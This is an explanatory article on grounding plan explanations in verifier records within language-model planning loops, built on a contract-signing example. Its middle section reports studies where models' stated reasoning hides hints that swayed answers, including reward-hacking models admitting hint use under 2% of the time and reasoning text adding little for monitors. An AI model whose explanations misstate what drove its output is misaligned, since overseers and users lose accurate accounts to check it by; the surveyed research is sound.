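# Verifier-grounded explanations in language-model planning loops

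## Plans, checks and the two places an explanation can come from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Dedicated search programs traditionally did this work. In the 2020s people began asking large language models to write plans too. A plan that reads well can still fail partway through, so some systems pass the model's plan to a verifier, a separate program that tests it. The verifier may be a plan validator, a model checker or a simulator. As it runs, it produces a verification record, which lists the facts it tested and the result of each test.

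Someone who receives a plan may want to know why it contains the steps it does, and a system can draw its explanation from either of two places. It can ask the language model to explain its own plan, which produces narration, an account tied to no check. Or it can build a verifier-grounded explanation from the verification record, with each factual claim pointing to an entry there. The two may look alike, but they rest on different evidence and, less obviously, answer different questions.

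### What makes a plan valid

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Actions change the state. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before an agent can carry it out, its add effects are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects are the facts it makes false. Kambhampati, in *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, a 2024 tutorial, gives the same three lists in everyday words: what needs to be true before the action, what will be true after it and what will be false. If *s* is the state before action *a*, the state afterwards is

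`s' = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)`

That is, take the old state, strike out whatever *a* deletes, put in whatever *a* adds, and leave everything else as it was.

The goal is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds in the final state. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, use a more general definition in which each action also has a cost, so one can check whether a valid plan has the lowest cost. Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the plan.

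The domain model is the formal description of the available actions. Many planning programs read domain models written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for actions, preconditions and effects. A PDDL task consists of a domain, which lists the actions, and a problem, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

A small office task makes a convenient example. An agent must send a client a contract that is both dated and signed. The client's address is on file, so the starting state contains one fact, *address*. The goal is *sent*, and the agent has four actions:

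| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | none | have | nothing |
| date | have | dated | signed |
| sign | have | signed | nothing |
| send | have, dated, signed, address | sent | nothing |

The only delete effect is that *date* removes *signed*, because dating the contract alters it and invalidates any signature already on it. After the agent has fetched and signed the contract, the state is {address, have, signed}. Applying *date* changes this to {address, have, dated}, and *send* cannot be applied in that state. Dating the contract before signing it avoids the problem. A validator finds the difference by applying the update rule one step at a time.

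### Two sentences about one step

Suppose the model proposes the plan fetch, date, sign, send, and the user asks about the third step. A narrated explanation might be "I signed the contract after dating it because that is the proper order for legal documents." The verification record would contain something more like "Step 3, sign: precondition *have* true before the step, *signed* true after it."

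The narrated sentence makes one claim about legal custom and another about motive. Either could be correct, but the domain model contains no facts about custom or motive, so no check supports the sentence. In contrast, anyone with the plan and the table of actions can recompute the record's entry. Narration can also be accurate about the domain. For example, a model might well write that dating the contract would have voided the signature. But narration isn't linked to a test, so a reader who has only the narration cannot tell an accurate sentence from an invented one.

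Many models now write a long "chain of thought" before their answer, and they can also write an explanation afterwards on request. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of narration from each other and from tool calls and their results, which must have a meaning outside the model. A verifier's output counts as a tool result.

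### Why the plan works, and why the model proposed it

Planning researchers distinguished two senses of "why" before language models entered the field. *Explainable Planning* (2017) distinguishes making sense of a plan from explaining why a planner made its decisions, and *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) separates describing how a plan works from explaining why the planner suggests it. Chakraborti and colleagues make a related distinction between explanations of the planning algorithm, which mostly help the people who debug it, and explanations of the domain model, which are more common and suit end users. Explanations of the model can ignore the algorithm because anyone who has the model can evaluate a solution without knowing how the planner found it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) keeps the same division.

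For the contract, a justification of the plan is that *sign* comes third because *send* needs *signed*, which *date* would have erased. An account of the process would describe what happened inside the model when it put *sign* third. The model may have worked out the consequence of the delete effect, followed the order of tasks in the user's prompt, or reproduced a common phrase from its training data. The verification record is the same in each case because the verifier receives only the finished plan, so it provides a justification but no information about the process. Passing verification also doesn't show that a plan is better than other valid plans, such as one that fetches the contract twice.

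An explanation can correctly justify an answer and still give a false account of how the model reached it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When asked for 36 + 59, the model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, which handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That method does prove that the sum is 95, but the description left out a good part of how the model got there.

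In planning, the gap between why a plan works and how a model arrived at it shows up when researchers change things that a verifier ignores. *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the LLM-Modulo design for pairing language models with outside checkers, reports tests of GPT-4 on 600 block-stacking problems and on 600 with the names disguised, so that picking up a block became "attacking" an object. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the plain problems and 1 of the disguised ones. The disguise leaves every precondition and effect in place, so for any given plan a validator would produce the same record with different labels. GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words to arrive at its plans, and no list of satisfied preconditions could have revealed that. The model is long out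 of date, but the lesson does not depend on its scores.

Claims about process can be tested, but this takes repeated experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests them by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a function called `randomNum` as 2 to 9, when it was really 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake. Each investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments, whereas confirming that *have* was true before *sign* takes a single lookup. Even after these experiments, the team treats only the measured outcomes as ground truth, not the resulting explanation. Three tools that read the model's internal activations did not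 help an outside agent predict those outcomes.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

If a model's explanations reliably reflected what drove its output, narration could fill the gap that the verifier leaves. Researchers usually test this by planting a cue whose influence they can measure and checking whether the model's text mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the reordering and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

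Unlike those models, later systems were trained to reason at length, but Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young describes the design in *Lie to Me* (2026), the experimenters inserted six kinds of hint into questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and an answer placed in metadata. The experimenters then counted only the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When reinforcement learning had trained models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

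Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. So the low figures of 2025 don't apply to every model. The measured rate also depends on how cases are classified, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

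All of these tests put the cue in the prompt, but planning agents get much of their information through tools that read calendars, mailboxes and databases. The newest measurement, from August 2026, compares the two routes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built 5,000 test prompts that contain a cue to the user's preferences, plus 100 controls without one. In one scenario, the model discusses a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. One automated judge saw only the answer and decided whether it followed the preference. Another saw only the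 reasoning and decided whether it recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The analysis kept only cases where the same model took no firm side without the cue.

On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision to follow the preference less often when the cue came from a tool, and also less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool returns ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. Across all prompts with a cue, answers that followed the preference without a recorded decision were 3 to 21 points more common when the cue came from a tool. An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this difference on seven models and widened it on four. On some of those seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the instruction made the reasoning about user messages worse.

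The experiments used single-turn opinion questions with a tool call that the experimenters had already filled in, and Gema and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism. Still, the result is directly relevant to planning loops. For example, a tool might return an email thread in which the agent's manager insists on signing last. The model might put *sign* after *date* because of that email but cite legal custom in its explanation. The verifier would correctly pass the plan, but the user would be left with a false idea of where the ordering came from.

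The user may also see less than the researchers did. Some products hide the reasoning text or replace it with a tidied summary, as Kambhampati and colleagues note of OpenAI's o1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% the reasoning text mentioned the hint and the visible answer did not. In 32.4% both did, and in 11.8% neither did. The paper sorts cases by keyword, which can show that a text mentions the hint but not that it describes the hint's influence on the answer.

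### The case for reading it anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-cue tests treat omission as misreporting, though any short text about a vast computation has to leave things out. On three small models, the usual test marked at least 80% of the relevant cases as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the text had influenced the answers even though it never mentioned the hint. They also found that when the hint was a professor's opinion, drawing more samples raised the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it to nearly 90% for one model, though the chance stayed under 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped for hints in metadata or visual marks.

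The distinction is sound, and it means that reasoning is not necessarily fake just because it omits the hint. It is less helpful to the user of a planning system, who reads only one explanation rather than sixteen and may have been asking about the very cause it omits.

Planted cues may also exaggerate how often the problem arises. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts by asking models both whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued fluently for "yes" to both. The paper reports rates of up to 13% for production models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that acknowledged a quarter of the planted hints. The low rates don't refute the planted-hint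 results, because the two tests measure different failures and contradictory answers to a reversed question are a narrow target.

Explanations may be more faithful in planning because the tasks are harder. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can tilt an opinion toward a user's politics without writing anything down, but a forty-step plan may be different, since a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Gema and colleagues accept that their results might look different on such tasks. The evidence from planning itself is less encouraging. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained models on the search traces of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and wrote a validator for the traces the models then produced in mazes. The possible errors it lists include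 a final plan that differs from the one the model's own trace yields. Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group has long been sceptical of language models as planners, review such checks and find the logical connection from trace to solution lacking.

Even Barez and colleagues recommend keeping chains of thought for communication and monitoring. Gema and colleagues measured the monitoring value in their setting by asking a second model to detect tailored answers with and without the reasoning text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the text raised a strong monitor's score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, with no detectable gain when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained 0.02 to 0.03 on both routes. Although these gains are small, the reasoning text is probably still worth reading for a developer who wants to know why a model keeps putting *sign*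 before *date*, because it can suggest hypotheses to test by editing the prompt. A user who only wants to know whether the contract will carry a valid signature when it goes out can skip the text and read the record's entry for *send*.

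## How a language model and outside checkers produce a plan together

In the LLM-Modulo design of Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model proposes a plan, outside programs test it, and the model tries again if the plan fails. A critic is any component that judges a candidate plan. Hard critics test correctness, and soft critics judge style or preference.

### One cycle, from request to sign-off

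The cycle starts with a specification, the formal statement of the goal, rules and constraints that the plan must meet. Users often leave things out, and the language model can help fill them in. For the contract task, the specification consists of the starting fact *address*, the goal *sent* and the table of four actions. The model guesses a plan from this specification, for example fetch, sign, date, send.

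Critics may need the plan in different notations. A plan validator reads PDDL, for example, while a critic that checks deadlines may need a timeline. A reformulator attached to each critic translates the candidate plan into the right notation. Language models are good at this, and a syntax checker can catch malformed output, but a well-formed translation can still misstate the plan. Some translations also leave the critic unable to reach a verdict. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated planning problems for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system obeys a stated rule. The possible outcomes were valid, invalid and unknown, and the paper warns that counting unknowns as valid can make the whole system look more reliable than it is.

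The hard critics then test the translated plan, and may check that each action's preconditions hold, that the timings fit or that there are enough resources. For PDDL plans, the hard critic can be VAL, a standard plan validator. In the contract example, VAL would reject the candidate at step 4 because *signed* no longer holds. A soft critic might judge whether a person would find the plan easy to follow. A language model can be the soft critic because no guarantee of correctness depends on its judgment.

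A critic's feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, a list of every error or a suggested repair. A component called the meta controller combines the feedback into the next prompt. It may take the critiques in turn, have a language model summarise them, or change the prompt to get a different kind of plan. The model then generates another plan, perhaps fetch, date, sign, send. Once all the hard critics pass a plan, the system returns it to the user or carries it out.

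People help write the domain model once and clarify each new problem once, but they do not prompt the language model round by round. That would take too much of their time, and Kambhampati and colleagues also worry that someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

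If the system keeps a log, each stage leaves something that an explanation could cite:

| Stage | What it leaves behind | What an explanation could draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Goal, starting facts, constraints | "The goal was to send the contract." |
| Candidate plan | The steps, and perhaps reasoning text | The order of the steps; the reasoning is only narration |
| Reformulation | The translated plan | Which version of the plan the critic tested |
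| Hard critics | A result for each test | "*signed* was true before *send*." |
| Soft critics | A rating or comment | A judgment of style, labelled as one |
| Pooled feedback | Errors in rejected candidates | "Signing before dating failed, because dating removed *signed*." |
| Sign-off | The hard critics that passed the final plan | The list of tests that the plan passed |

The errors in rejected candidates can help explain to a user why the plan doesn't do something else, but only if the model proposed that alternative. An explanation should take these errors directly from the critics' output, because the meta controller's prompt may be a language model's summary of that output.

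### What the loop guarantees

A sound verifier never passes a plan that fails the conditions it is meant to test. If the hard critics are sound, the loop is also sound, because it outputs only plans they have passed, no matter how many bad ones the model writes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes this point about a robot that stacks blocks according to GPT-4's plans. A validator checks each plan first, so the robot carries out only valid ones. The guarantee covers only what the critics test, and it is relative to the domain model they use.

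A complete planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists. The loop comes with no such promise, because the critics can mostly only accept or reject what the model offers. If the model has probability *p* of guessing a valid plan on each independent attempt, its chance of finding one within *k* rounds is

`1 − (1 − p)^k`

A low *p* means the user often gets no plan, but it does not affect whether the plans the user does get are valid.

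A plan validator does not try to prove that a task is unsolvable, which limits how a system can explain a failure. If fifteen candidates fail, the record supports "no candidate passed in fifteen rounds" but not "the task is impossible". Other tools can prove and certify that a task has no solution, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes.

### Early results

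In the first experiments with VAL in the loop, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, the standard block-stacking domain, and to 70% in Logistics, a delivery domain. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, the version with disguised names. VAL applied the same standard in all three, so the difference came from the plans the language model proposed. Even in Mystery Blocksworld, every plan the system returned was valid under the domain model.

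Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, moved the design to travel and scheduling problems written in ordinary language. A format critic first checked that a program could read the model's answer, and constraint critics then tested its content. For multi-city trips, one critic compared the length of each stay with the request, another looked up whether the flights existed, and another checked that the traveller would be in the right city for each event. The model had ten rounds. GPT-4o's results were:

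| Task | Direct prompting | Ten rounds with critics |
|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (180 requests) | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Trip Planning (1,600) | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Meeting Planning (1,000) | 49.1% | 59.8% |
| Calendar Scheduling (1,000) | 56.1% | 83.3% |

On the 200 hardest trips, with ten cities each, GPT-4o went from no correct answers to six. The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the loop could check its plans with the same tests that would grade them. This is a reasonable way to try out the design, but it shows how the loop performs when good tests already exist. In Meeting Planning, the goal was to see as many friends as possible, but the only constraint critic checked whether each meeting was feasible. Its approval would support the claim that the schedule works, but not that it includes as many friends as possible.

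### How much feedback the model needs

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether GPT-4 improves more when a critic tells it what went wrong. They used 100 problems in each of four domains: the two block-stacking domains, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (giving connected points different colours). A sound verifier gave the model up to 15 rounds of feedback at one of three levels of detail. In another condition, the model got no feedback. It received the original prompt each time, and the verifier picked out any correct answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

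| Domain | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four domains, telling GPT-4 about its errors made little difference. Most of the gain came from generating many attempts and using a verifier to find a good one. Starting over each time also uses far fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

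Blocksworld is an exception, since naming the first error raised the result from 60% to 87%. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem on every attempt, 15 fresh attempts would solve more than 99% of them. They solved 68%, which suggests that GPT-4 failed some problems almost every time it started over. Naming the error may have helped it stop repeating a mistake.

Detail also seems to matter more when a model trains on the feedback. *When Does AI Make Fewer Mistakes in Planning?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a 2025 method in which a model writes out the state after every action and a validator checks each step. A version of Llama-3 trained this way produced valid plans for 94% of Blocksworld problems, 79% of Logistics problems and 64% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. The gains were largest when the validator's feedback specified the violated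 condition.

The feedback a model needs to fix a plan differs from the explanation a user needs. Feedback concerns plans that failed, while a user usually asks about the plan that passed. GPT-4 might have needed only "wrong, try again" to get from "fetch, sign, date, send" to a valid plan, but that message doesn't include the reason dating must come before signing. An engineer could reasonably cut the feedback to one word to save money, but should still log every test so that the system can explain the plan to users. GPT-4 was found to make little use of detailed criticism, but this isn't evidence that people would make little use of detailed explanations.

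### A rule-based gate and a model that checks itself

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated household robots. Its verifier is about 250 lines of Python and never calls a language model. It tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. Each action has fixed rules. For example, to pick something up, the robot must have found an object and have nothing in its hand. The verifier checks the plan one action at a time. If an action breaks a rule, the verifier stops and returns the step number, the action and a named reason, such as a code for trying to pick up an object before finding one. The language model then rewrites that part of the plan.

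The checker stops at the first violation, so it returns at most one error. For a plan that passes, it returns an empty list of violations and the final state. That is all the loop needs, but explaining step 3, for example, would require the state before step 3. The system would have to save that state or run the checker again, which takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

Across four models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions that violated preconditions. When Bui and colleagues added it to a planner with no other safeguards, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. The simulator's verdict is separate from the gate's rules, so it provides an independent measure of the gate's effect. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already had more structure. On a separate benchmark with its own scoring, the gate made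 the plans of two small models more executable but not those of a 14-billion-parameter model, and correctness did not change.

The last result is consistent with what the gate tests, which is whether each action is allowed, not whether the plan does what the user wanted. In the simulator, about 96% of SAGE's steps met the strict preconditions, but in a blinded sample of 72 items, human raters judged that SAGE completed 53% of its tasks. The gate's output could therefore support an explanation that the robot's hand was empty before it picked up the potato, but not a claim that the plan would complete the user's task.

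*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the verifier's job to the same language model that carries out the task. The system keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. It prompts the model to fill in a form at the start of each new goal, after a failure, and after a significant change in the situation. The form records whether the current goal serves the whole task, whether it is ready to attempt, any missing prerequisite, and the evidence. The system adds a missing prerequisite to the top of the stack as a new goal. If the current goal no longer serves the task, the system drops it and returns to the goal below.

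On the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs across simulated apps, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 8.6% to 30.7%, and that of GPT-4o from 30.2% to 31.7%. In one task, the agent had to settle a dinner bill on the payment app Venmo. Its first call returned error 401 because it had no access token. The model marked the goal as blocked and named logging in as the missing prerequisite. The agent then logged in and passed all ten of the task's tests. Two simpler agents kept making unauthorised or malformed calls, and passed one and four of the tests.

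The completed form combines output from the app with the model's own claims, though it looks much like a verification record. The error message came from the app, so an explanation can cite it as the reason for logging in. The model itself judged that the goal served the user's task, and it also wrote the text in the "evidence" field. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken judgment of readiness can corrupt the stack.

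### Why a pass from a model is weaker evidence

Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4 as a verifier. It accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones, so about a third of the plans it accepted were invalid. In Mystery Blocksworld it accepted almost no invalid plans, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 100 of 103 valid plans. Its written critiques often misstated whether preconditions held, which is the kind of fact an explanation would include.

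Small models newer than GPT-4, with up to 27 billion parameters, have a similar weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, had such models judge candidate answers to planning questions, and the judgments were right 50% of the time on average. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models' judgments did not reflect all the information in their activations. In the same study, larger models and longer reasoning improved the skills that plan validation needs, such as working out whether an action is allowed and what it changes, but did little for judging which states are reachable.

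A theoretical result helps explain why some plans are harder for models to check than others. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to verify longer ones if no action deletes a fact or if every listed effect always changes something. In these domains a transformer can tell whether a fact is true by counting, for example by comparing how many actions added the fact with how many deleted it.

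Counting additions and deletions doesn't work for the contract. Both *sign, date* and *date, sign* add *signed* once and delete it once, but the contract ends up signed only in the second sequence. *Date* deletes *signed* even if nobody has signed yet, so its listed effect sometimes changes nothing. A checker has to find the last action that affected the signature. For some domains of this kind, Sarrof and colleagues prove that a transformer shouldn't be expected to generalise to longer plans. Effects that depend on the current state can be harder still. VAL avoids these problems by carrying the whole state forward from each step to the next.

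Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained small models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. On Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also toggles its neighbours, the models did no better than chance when the rules used state-dependent effects. They generalised perfectly when the rules instead had separate actions for each situation. The theory does not cover models that reason in text before answering, which could write out each state much as VAL does. Many common planning domains are also of the easier kind.

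These results don't rule out a good model-based checker, but they mean that its reliability can change with the length of a plan and how the rules are written. A user can't see either effect in the word "passed", so an explanation should name the checker. A pass from VAL establishes that the plan is valid under the domain model, while a pass from a language model is an estimate whose reliability depends on the model's error rate on similar plans.

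### Whether strong models still need the loop

Language models can now plan on formal benchmarks, although the 2024 case for LLM-Modulo rested partly on the claim that they cannot. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them without any tools, the best of three leading planning programs solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 solved only 152. Gemini recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, but in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names.

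Newer models do better still on some puzzles, but their performance remains uneven. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on both execution and coordination without tools or feedback. On the topological puzzles of *MindTopo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on planning tasks. It reached 81.9% at the easy level, where people scored 99.9%.

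If a model's first plan is nearly always valid, there is little reason to run fifteen rounds of criticism. SAGE's gate helps better planners less, which also weighs against a long loop. High validity is a much weaker reason to skip a single check. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded the failures, because the models are not guaranteed to find a plan, or to produce a valid one when they do. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved. Even the paper reporting perfect scores on sliding puzzles warns that seeing no errors does not establish that the chance of error is zero.

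Even a strong planner's narration may leave out what influenced the answer. It can also misdescribe a valid plan. In the sliding puzzles, the prompt asked for the shortest plan, but Astra's plans were on average 8.3 moves longer than necessary. If Astra had described each plan as the shortest, it would often have been wrong, even though the plans worked. A record of satisfied preconditions would not have supported that description, and a separate check of plan length would have shown that it was false.

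Some researchers now have strong models write things that are harder to check than a single plan. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs meant to solve every problem in a domain. In all 13 domains tested, the proof checker Lean accepted the programs, and VAL accepted the plans they produced for six test problems per domain. For seven domains, the model's first method also yielded a proof that the program always finds a plan, which Lean accepted. In those seven domains, pairing a strong model with stricter outside checkers provided the completeness that an ordinary loop lacks.

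### When a solver can do the planning

A more basic objection is that the language model could translate the user's request into PDDL and leave the search to an existing planning program. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when such a program can handle the problem, using it may take orders of magnitude less computation. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the planning programs ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. Planning programs also still have a clear advantage when the user needs the shortest plan.

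Planning programs don't always finish, though. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while two planning programs with a five-minute limit solved between 7 and 31. The experimenters chose problems that would strain the planning programs. Kambhampati and colleagues reply more broadly that a solver restricts the user to problems its notation can express, whereas critics are easier to combine and can cover requirements that no single solver handles. A pass from some of those critics means only that they found no fault. Still, the objection to the loop seems right for a problem that fits a solver and isn't too large for it, and in that case the loop is an inefficient way to search.

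Using a solver need not change the explanation, since VAL can check the solver's plan and leave the same kind of record. The main risk then becomes an error in translating the goal into PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. In the remaining cases, a solver could find a valid plan for the wrong goal, and VAL would pass it. The user could catch the mistake only if the explanation also stated the goal that VAL had checked.

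## From a validator's record to reasons for each step

A plan validator simulates the plan, applying the definition of validity one action at a time:

```
state = starting facts
for each action in the plan:
    test whether each precondition is in state
    if any is missing, stop: the plan is invalid
    state = (state \ deletes) ∪ adds
test whether each goal fact is in state
the plan is valid if all of them are
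```

The validator never searches for alternatives, so its running time grows only in proportion to the plan's length. If the system keeps the result of every test and the state after every action, it has a verification record detailed enough to explain individual steps.

For the contract, this is the record of the candidate fetch, sign, date, send:

| Step | Preconditions tested | State afterwards |
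|---|---|---|
| Start | | address |
| 1. fetch | none | address, have |
| 2. sign | have: true | address, have, signed |
| 3. date | have: true | address, have, dated |
| 4. send | have: true; dated: true; signed: **false**; address: true | not reached |

*Date* removed *signed* at step 3, so *send* fails at step 4. With the two middle steps swapped, the plan passes:

| Step | Tests | State afterwards |
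|---|---|---|
| Start | | address |
| 1. fetch | none | address, have |
| 2. date | have: true | address, have, dated |
| 3. sign | have: true | address, have, dated, signed |
| 4. send | have: true; dated: true; signed: true; address: true | address, have, dated, signed, sent |
| Goal | sent: true | |

The validator runs six precondition tests on each plan. The rejected plan passes five of them, and the valid plan passes all six and the goal test.

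Real failures can be just as easy to locate. In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) gave language models planning tasks with extra constraints. In one task, the agent had to reach a red ball, never unlock a green door, and move a purple box to a particular room. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to drop the box while facing a door, although the rules required it to face an empty space. DeepSeek-R1 ignored the instruction about where the box should go.

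The green-door constraint applies to every state in the run, so testing each action's preconditions would not catch a violation. The LEXICON software therefore translates the task into an equivalent one without such constraints, and a validator checks the plan against the translation. An explanation then has to restate any failed test in terms of the original task, because the user has never seen the translated version.

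### Causal links as reasons

Each passed test shows that a fact was true when the plan needed it. To explain why the plan contains a particular step, a system also has to know which action made the fact true. It can find out by looking back from the test to the most recent action that added the fact, or to the starting state if no action did. The result is a causal link, which connects the action that makes a fact true to the later action or goal that needs it. The seven passed tests of the valid plan give seven links:

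| Fact | Made true by | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| have | fetch | date |
| have | fetch | sign |
| have | fetch | send |
| dated | date | send |
| signed | sign | send |
| address | starting state | send |
| sent | send | goal |

To answer "why is this step here?", the system follows the links forward from the step. *Sign* is there because *send* needs *signed*, and *send* is there because the goal is *sent*. *Fetch* is there because all three later steps need the contract. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues formalized this kind of reasoning in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*. They write the information about a plan as logical formulas and construct each explanation as a proof from those formulas. Their plans also record which larger task each action belongs to, so an explanation can refer to that task.

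The links also show when a step has no purpose. The plan *fetch*, *sign*, *date*, *sign*, *send* is valid, but *date* removes the first signature before *send* requires it. No link leads from the first *sign*, so the agent could skip it. If a plan fetches the contract twice, looking back to the most recent action produces a link only from the second *fetch*, although either would have been enough. An accurate explanation would say that the plan needs one of the two. Deleting a step and running the validator again is a simple way to check whether that particular step matters.

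None of the seven links connects *date* with *sign*, so the links alone don't explain why dating comes first. *Date* can't come between *sign* and *send*, because its delete effect would remove *signed*, which *send* needs. It can't come after *send* either, because *send* also needs *dated*, so it has to come before *sign*. A system that saved only the list of passed tests could not work this out without the domain model, because the list doesn't include delete effects.

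Some orderings have no reason behind them. Suppose the address were not on file and the agent had to look it up, which it could do at any point before *send*. If the user asked why the lookup came second, the correct answer would be that it didn't have to. A model explaining its own plan could easily make up a reason.

### Questions that need more than the record

The record describes one run of one plan. Many reasonable questions are about other plans, or about the model that wrote this one.

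| Question | What the record contains | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why not sign before dating? | Nothing, unless the model proposed that plan | Run the validator on the alternative |
| Does every valid plan include *sign*? | Only that this one does | Remove *sign* from the domain model and prove that no valid plan remains |
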